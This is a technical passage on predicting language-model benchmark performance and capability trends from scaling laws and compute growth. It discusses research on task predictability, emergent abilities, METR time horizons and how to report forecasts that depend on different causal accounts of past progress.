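The best-known success of the two-step method comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, with various numbers of tokens per parameter. For the second step, they used this formula:

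average error rate = ε - k × e^(-γL)

The error rate is the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tasks, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants.

The loss formula, fitted to five small models trained on RedPajama, predicted the losses of two much larger training runs to within 0.7%. The first was a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as all five small runs together. The second was a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. The task formula, fitted to the same five models and a sixth with 1.4 billion parameters, predicted the average error rate to within 3.6% of the true value for the first large run and within 0.05% for the second.

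The 0.05% error is probably partly luck, since the same method missed by 2.9% on RefinedWeb. It also depends on the sixth model, without which the prediction error for the 6.9-billion-parameter model rose to 10.6%. The same five small models therefore predicted this model's loss about 15 times as accurately as its average error rate.

Predictions for single tasks were much worse. The table gives the errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, as a percentage of the true error rate.

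| Training data | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBook QA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

If a model really got 30% of the questions wrong, an error of 82% would mean a forecast of either 55% or 5%.

Averages are easier to predict for two reasons. Errors that differ from task to task partly cancel, so if 17 tasks each had an independent error of 10 points, their average would typically be off by 2.4 points. Averaging also makes the curve less steep, because tasks start to improve at different losses. If three tasks followed the invented curve above but had midpoints at losses of 2.5, 2.2 and 1.9, a 1% error in a loss of 2.2 would change their average by less than 3 points instead of 8.

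But an average score can rise smoothly while the score on one task jumps and the score on another falls, so it is little help in forecasting a particular skill. The choice of tasks also made the average easier to predict. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model of about 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This excluded tasks on which all the small models were still near chance, which are the hardest to forecast. They report that adding tasks like MMLU, where their models scored close to chance, does not invalidate the results. But this is a weak test, because a score that stays at chance is easy to predict until it starts to rise.

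### How often single tasks follow the formula

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks and sorted them by the shape of the curve. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 fell into five groups: tasks whose scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, or showed no trend, and "breakthrough" tasks, whose scores an S-shaped curve describes better.

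The paper describes the 18 tasks as a close fit to a linear scaling law, meaning that the score follows a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss, as in Gadre and colleagues' formula. The paper gives no numerical cutoff for a close fit, such as a minimum R², so another analyst might sort borderline tasks differently. The share of tasks that could ever be predicted may also be higher than 39%, because a breakthrough task may follow a regular S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat part, and some tasks without a trend may have been too hard for models of this size.

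The two papers' results are compatible, since one forecasts an average over selected tasks and the other describes the tasks one by one.

Lourie and colleagues also show that the apparent relationship can depend on the text used to measure loss. In one example, they compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. At the same loss on held-out C4 text, the RedPajama models scored higher on CoQA. The C4 models scored higher when the researchers instead compared models at the same loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

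The two plots showed the same models and scores and differed only in the horizontal axis. A likely explanation is that C4 is filtered English text with little code, so a model trained on it needs a lot of compute to reach a given loss on code, and by then it has become good at English conversation. On HellaSwag, models trained on the two datasets followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 but separate curves when it was measured on code. Curves that match with one validation text may therefore separate with another, so it is worth repeating the plot with a second text.

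One remedy is to predict task performance from many losses at once. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) models accuracy as a function of losses on many validation sets and reports low errors on 14 benchmarks. An accurate fit required more than 200 validation sets. Measuring so many losses takes fairly little compute because each training run yields several partly trained models, but using so many inputs makes it easier to fit accidental patterns.

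The details of the test matter too. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those from *DataDecide* on ten tasks that both projects used. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean scaling law in *DataDecide*. The two projects used different architectures and prompts, and Gadre and colleagues also used a version of the test with fewer answer options. BoolQ had no visible trend in *DataDecide*, but only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues left another task, SIQA, out of their analysis because the scoring software behind at least some of Gadre and colleagues' experiments contained wrong answer keys.

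### Fitting scores directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, skip the loss and fit the score itself:

-log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. The formula has only two constants per benchmark and can produce an S-shaped curve.

They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For the main forecast, they used 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They left scores less than 5 points above chance out of the fit because those were too noisy.

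| Method | Average error, as a share of the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct, with the formula above | 2.0% |
| Direct, with a more flexible formula | 2.7% |
| Two steps, with a straight line from loss to accuracy | 6.7% |
| Two steps, with an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy | 6.4% |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to the second step amplifying errors from the first, as in the invented example. On ARC Challenge, the two-step method with an S-shaped curve fitted the existing runs more closely than the flexible direct formula did, but its forecast was worse.

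The paper also reports an average error of 4.7% for the direct formula across all 12 benchmarks, so the 2.0% may cover a different selection. For single tasks, the error ranged from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of math problems. On LBPP, a coding test, the error was 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the true score because the models solved so few of the problems.

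These results are much better than Gadre and colleagues' forecasts for single tasks, but the tests aren't comparable. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated over a factor of 6.7 instead of 20, fitted their formula to larger models, and expressed the forecast error as a share of right answers instead of wrong ones. They were also comparing their own formula with a rival method.

The two-step method has an advantage when the number of tokens per parameter varies. Lourie and colleagues note from earlier studies that models with the same loss tend to get similar scores, even if they reached it with different combinations of size and data. One curve can therefore cover them all, while the direct approach needs separate terms for model size and data. With those terms, Krajewski and colleagues had an average error of 6.4% on held-out runs, including some with more compute and some with 160 tokens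 per parameter.

A direct fit still needs the earlier checks. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a ladder of models on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight of the tasks well, but the models scored no better than chance on code and math. With the other data mix, the same compute had produced useful coding ability. They acknowledge that the exponents may depend on the training recipe, and that forecasts become reliable only above a compute threshold that differs between tasks.

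More recent papers apply direct fits to later stages of training. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) fits average accuracy to the compute spent on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning. It estimates that ordinary training with six times the compute would raise accuracy only from 66.5% to 66.9%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits benchmark scores to the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. An S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale both fit the observed scores well, but they can't both hold indefinitely because only the S-shaped curve levels off.

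### Why wrong answers matter on multiple-choice tests

Part of the difficulty comes from how evaluators calculate the score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation for five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It starts with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. Removing the logarithm gives the probability. Dividing this by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share. Finally, the model gets a 1 if the correct option has the largest share and a 0 otherwise.

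For every question, the researchers measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models in a family. With the log-probability, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions on ARC Challenge. Removing the logarithm did not change rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing by the other options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and the last step lowered the correlations further. The correlations followed this order in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks, model families and summary statistics.

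The division does so much damage because it makes the result depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers too. In this invented example, a larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability that a smaller model does, but gets the question wrong.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of the most likely wrong answer | 0.015 | 0.050 |
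| Probability of the other two answers together | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Correct answer's share | 40% | 40% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

Larger models usually give more probability to the wrong options as well as the correct one, perhaps because they learn what a plausible answer looks like. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues say that averaging over questions doesn't cancel this variation. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them was nearly as probable as the correct answer.

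Some of the loss of correlation in the final step comes from scoring each question as 0 or 1. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, the correlation between score and compute is 0.58, even though nothing irregular has happened. This doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because the correct answer's share is continuous. A benchmark's accuracy can still be predictable even if scores on individual questions are erratic. Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks to within 4% of the true score.

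In an earlier version of their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that developers who want a predictable measure use the probability of the correct answer before the division. This measure is closer to the task than general loss, but developers can't use it to work out how many questions the model will get right.

### Sudden jumps in ability

The same issues underlie a dispute over whether models acquire some abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones could not predict it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then rose sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations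 or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did substantially better.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that this definition doesn't describe what happens inside a model. If developers had trained only large models, they could not have compared them with small models that failed, and no ability would have looked emergent.

In a more influential 2023 reply, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is correct. If the loss on each token is L, the model gives the whole answer a probability of e^(-10L). In this table, every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss.

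| Compute | Loss per token | Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test with 100 questions, the first model would probably get none right and the second about two. An analyst who saw only those scores would think the ability appeared around 100, though the loss had been falling at a constant rate.

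The last column follows the same formula that Krajewski and colleagues fit to benchmark scores. Taking the logarithm gives -log Q = 10L, so if L falls as a power of compute, -log Q does too. This may be one reason their formula works, though they leave the mechanism open. This relationship can't be the whole explanation, because real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions and often accept more than one wording.

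Wei and colleagues had already suggested that strict scoring might hide gradual progress. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they pointed out that strict scoring of long answers can't explain jumps on classification tasks, where a model only has to choose an option. They also noted that they couldn't use the smooth loss to predict the scale at which scores would rise.

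Some jumps in task performance remain even when continuous measures replace accuracy. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice benchmarks. It scored them by the probability of the correct answer and by the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. Both measures began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, just as accuracy did.

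This shows that continuous scoring doesn't always remove a jump, but both measures depend on the wrong answer options, so they don't rule out steady progress in the underlying log-probability. Part of the jump on MMLU may also come from learning the multiple-choice format, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on similar questions raised older models above chance. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which other jumps persisted when the metric changed.

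The evidence against unpredictable jumps is therefore strongest for long answers that must be exactly right. Even for these answers, the change in usefulness is real, because someone who needs the whole ten-token answer gets it 2% of the time from one model in the table and 37% of the time from a model with a hundred times the compute.

To forecast such a rise, developers need a measure that can register very low success rates. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI did this for GPT-4 by extrapolating the average logarithm of the success rate on coding problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute. The overall trend was smooth, but performance on some problems got worse before improving.

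## Using the results in a forecast

As the hypothetical laboratory example showed, confounding does little harm to a forecast while compute, data, methods and spending all keep growing at their past rates. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the forecast depends on how much that factor contributed to past gains.

### When one input changes pace

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that limits on power, capital or the wider economy may constrain compute growth.

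Good text could also run out before compute does. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula can be used to estimate the effect roughly. Starting from Chinchilla, a hundredfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss to 50% of its value if the model and the data each grew tenfold. If there were no new data and developers spent all the extra compute on a model a hundred times as large, the reducible loss would fall only to 73%. A forecast based on models trained while data was plentiful would still predict a fall to 50%.

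Developers can also change how they use compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT generation was about a hundred times larger than the one before, and continuing the pattern would have taken about 10^27 operations of pretraining. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably needed a smaller training run than GPT-4.5.

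The reason was a shift from pretraining to post-training, the stage in which developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. Most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques let developers use extra post-training to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. Epoch AI calls this a rough figure that varies by benchmark. Applying the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more time and experiments, so OpenAI used them on a smaller one.

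On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At the average slope for their three Llama families, a gain of that size would have required 28 times the compute if methods had stayed the same. A forecast that extended a curve of capability against training compute would have put GPT-5 slightly below GPT-4.5.

Extending the trend by date would have worked much better. The best score rose from 2.28 for o1 in December 2024 to 2.65 for GPT-5 eight months later, which matches the 0.55 points a year that Ho and colleagues found for frontier models overall. Their trend includes both models, so this is not an independent test. Other inputs had kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, including experiments and final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

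Part of the boost from post-training may have been temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months, and after that it could grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

### Three accounts of the same history

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies Ho and colleagues' method on a different scale. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or 2.32 doublings.

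Let a be the number of points that each doubling of compute adds, and h the number of points a year that would arrive even if compute stayed the same. The history gives one equation:

2.32 × a + h = 15

Many pairs of a and h satisfy it. The table shows what three of them predict.

| Account of the past gain | a | h | Points a year if compute still grows fivefold | Points a year if compute grows twofold |
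|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from compute | 6.5 | 0 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Half from compute, half from time | 3.2 | 7.5 | 15 | 10.7 |
| All from time | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The shares are assumptions. All three accounts fit the two growth rates equally well, so we can't tell from those rates which account is right. A longer history would not help as long as compute and time kept advancing together at the same rates. But after three years of twofold growth, the accounts would give total gains of 19, 32 and 45 points. The gap between the lowest and the highest is larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

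"Time" stands for all improvements over the years that did not come from larger training runs, including better algorithms, better data and more practice on benchmark tasks.

Evidence from outside the trend can narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues regress the index on the logarithm of compute across models and get about 4.5 points per doubling. By that estimate, everything else would contribute 4.5 points a year, and the forecast would be 9 points a year if compute doubled each year. But their pooled regression probably overstates the effect of compute.

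Ho and colleagues' estimates within model families avoid that problem. They imply that about 0.3 (range 0.1 to 0.5) of the 0.55 points a year on their scale would have occurred with compute held fixed. Applying the same shares to the 15 points gives a forecast of about 11 points a year (range 8 to 14) for twofold growth. The central forecast is close to the half-and-half account, but the range still covers most of the table.

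The conclusion also depends on which models' compute is measured. The fivefold growth describes the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. That is at most 0.63 doublings a year, so each doubling would have to add about 24 points for training compute alone to explain 15 points a year. This is more than five times the regression estimate. The all-compute account is therefore hard to defend if "compute" means the final training run of the best model, though it could still hold for a broader measure that includes experiments.

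The figure of 15 points a year also depends on the starting date. Ho and colleagues used a program to locate a break in their own series, and it found one in April 2024. The series rose 0.35 points a year before the break and 0.69 after. A forecaster who expects the pace from before the break to return should cut every figure in the table by about half.

### Whether better methods need more compute

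The half-and-half account assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate, with the same effect, if compute growth slowed. Cunningham and colleagues question this. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress with a formula like

capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. An improvement in A then helps equally at any scale. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

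capability = min(A, T) × T

Here a better method helps only if there is enough compute to use it. While T is larger than A, the two formulas give the same result. Once A exceeds T, capability equals T², so further improvements in methods add nothing until compute catches up.

Suppose the half-and-half account is right about the past, with methods (A) and compute (T) each growing fivefold a year and every doubling of capability adding 3.2 points to the index. Compute growth then drops to twofold a year, while methods keep improving at the same rate. Under the first formula, the index rises by 10.7 points a year. Under the second, it rises by only 6.5 points a year once methods have overtaken compute, because each doubling of T doubles capability twice. The all-compute account also forecasts 6.5 points a year, even though half of the past gain in this scenario came from better methods.

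The slowdown might not show immediately. If compute were ten times what the newest methods needed when compute growth slowed, the index would keep rising by 10.7 points a year for about two and a half years, then by 6.5 points a year.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation for why past methods worked best at large scale. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that improve small training runs. Scarce compute would give them a reason, as it already does for academic laboratories.

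| Reading of past progress | Points a year if compute grows twofold | Points a year if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Methods help equally at any scale | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Methods help only with more compute | 6.5 | 0 |
| Developers chose methods that suit growing compute | Close to 6.5 at first, then up to 10.7 | Close to 0 at first, then up to 7.5 |

The last row assumes that developers would eventually improve small runs as quickly as they had improved large ones. Nobody knows how long they would take to shift their focus to small runs, and some of the best ideas may not work at that scale.

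The paper's claim that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the first formula is wrong is too strong, because their largest savings come from extrapolating from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The extreme alternative doesn't match their results either. As Cunningham and colleagues summarize them, pretraining methods became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale, so some of the progress did not need larger runs. The truth probably lies between the first two rows.

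### Time horizons and release dates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the other measure that forecasters use most, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. It then plots the horizons against the models' release dates.

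This trend doesn't include compute as a variable, so extending it into the future assumes that everything that improved over the same period, including compute, will keep improving at the same pace.

METR (2026) gave three doubling times in January 2026, depending on which models the trend included. The last column applies each one to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes and counts a month as 167 hours of work.

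| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in horizon each year | Time until models reach a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2023 onward | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 onward | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

The first row combines the current tasks with older estimates for early models such as GPT-2. These figures also predate a correction that METR made to its analysis in March 2026.

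*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, points out that errors in the level of the horizon matter much less than errors in the doubling time. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At the fastest doubling time, starting from 170 minutes instead of 320 would add less than three months to the forecast, whereas the choice of window changes it by a year and a half.

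*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. As with miscounted parameters, an error of the same percentage everywhere shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The analysis could not test for an error that grows with task length. If METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, for example, the recorded times would be too short for long tasks, and the doubling time would be wrong.

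Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally difficult for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated how difficulty for AI relates to human time without assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the speed of the trend since 2024 may come from models that were crossing this easier range, such as GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about 5 minutes.

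METR gives its own warnings about these numbers. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under measured conditions, so the times for the rest are estimates. Changing the set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. In a May 2026 notice on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had. It also explains there that the tasks are cleaner than real work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

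In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

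In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between tests and work is growing. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that models completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If he is right, an accurate forecast of the horizon could still be a poor forecast of useful work.

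### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replace the calendar with compute. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, and developers improve methods by spending compute on experiments. If both uses of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate:

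future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

All of these are rates on a logarithmic scale. If compute had grown fivefold a year, its growth would halve at about 2.2-fold.

They apply this to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the 2019 to 2025 trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

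The proportional slowdown follows more from the model's assumptions than from the data. In the model, compute is the only source of better methods, so all horizon growth comes from compute, some of it through research. A variant in the paper adds human researchers. In that variant, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, if the number of researchers kept growing as before.

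One check is to compare models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope fits both families reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with each doubling of compute lengthening the horizon by about 37%. This supports a direct effect of training compute. The comparison can't show whether methods would improve more slowly with less compute for experiments, because methods are constant within each family. Another limitation is that most of these horizons were estimated from benchmark scores.

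The slope also lets us compare three accounts here. If training compute grew fivefold a year, its direct effect explains about 57% of the growth measured by the 196-day doubling time.

| If the growth rate of compute halves | New doubling time |
|---|---|
| Methods slow down in proportion to compute | 393 days |
| Methods keep improving at their old pace | About 274 days |
| Compute has no effect | 196 days |

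In its original paper, METR expected something like the middle row. It thought limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but more investment in algorithms would make up for part of the loss.

The returns to compute may also be diminishing. The slope within the two families flattens slightly at the top, and when Whitfill and colleagues allow for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. However, their dates are based on the slow trend. If horizons kept doubling as fast as they have since 2023 or 2024, models would reach a one-month horizon before 2028, so a compute slowdown that began in 2028 would not delay this milestone.

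### An acceleration without faster compute growth

Recent results at Anthropic suggest that the pace of an input other than compute can change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report from November 2026, based on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. On Anthropic's own capability index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in compute is not the cause. Its best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in Anthropic's research, though it is very uncertain about this figure.

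If this is correct, a constant gain per doubling of compute or per year would not have predicted the change. The model of Whitfill and colleagues, which assumes that research labour, whether human or AI, does not limit progress, would not have predicted it either. A forecast that ignores AI's contribution to research could therefore be too low even if it predicts compute exactly.

The evidence is hard to assess from outside. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that a single jump with no lasting change of pace could explain the public models' results, and that only the unreleased models'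 results rule out that explanation.

Analysts also easily see breaks that aren't there. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate.

### How to report a forecast

A forecaster should say whether a forecast assumes that all the inputs will continue their trends together, as in "The index will rise by 15 points next year", or makes a causal claim, as in "It will rise by 11 points if compute grows only twofold". The causal claim needs much more support. A report on it might look like this, with the half-and-half account as the central forecast.

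| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by about 11 points a year if compute for the largest training runs grows twofold a year and methods keep their old pace |
| Checks passed | A trend fitted up to September 2024 came close to the following year's scores, though it was slightly low; estimates within model families give a similar share to compute |
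| Checks failed or not done | The families disagree about the slope; training methods changed in 2024; the index includes benchmarks that developers train for; no test shows that the methods work without more compute |
| Range over trend lines that fit nearly as well | 9 to 13 points a year |
| Range over causal accounts | 6.5 to 15 points a year |
| Result that would overturn the forecast | A total rise below 17 or above 26 points after two years of twofold growth |

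The range over trend lines uses the relative width of Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for frontier progress. It is about half as wide as the range over causal accounts, so reporting only the statistical interval would leave out most of the uncertainty. Forecasters who think one account is more likely can weight the accounts by probability, but they should publish those probabilities along with the average. Weighting all three equally gives 10.7 points a year, the same as the half-and-half account, so the average alone would hide the disagreement.

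The limits in the last row are the midpoints between the three accounts' two-year forecasts of 13, 21 and 30 points. A rise of 12 points would favour the all-compute account, but it would also fit the reading in which methods need more compute. The forecaster therefore has to state which measure of compute counts before the two years begin. Otherwise, someone who had tied capability to final training runs could have switched to total research compute after GPT-5 and claimed the forecast had been right.

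If compute growth never slows, this test will never take place. Developers could get some of the same information sooner by training an old recipe and a current one at several levels of compute, including small ones. Cunningham and colleagues ask for such measurements. If the current recipe saves as large a share of compute in small runs as in large ones, the 10.7 points a year become more credible. If most of the saving disappears in small runs, the forecast should move towards 6.5, at least for the first few years.
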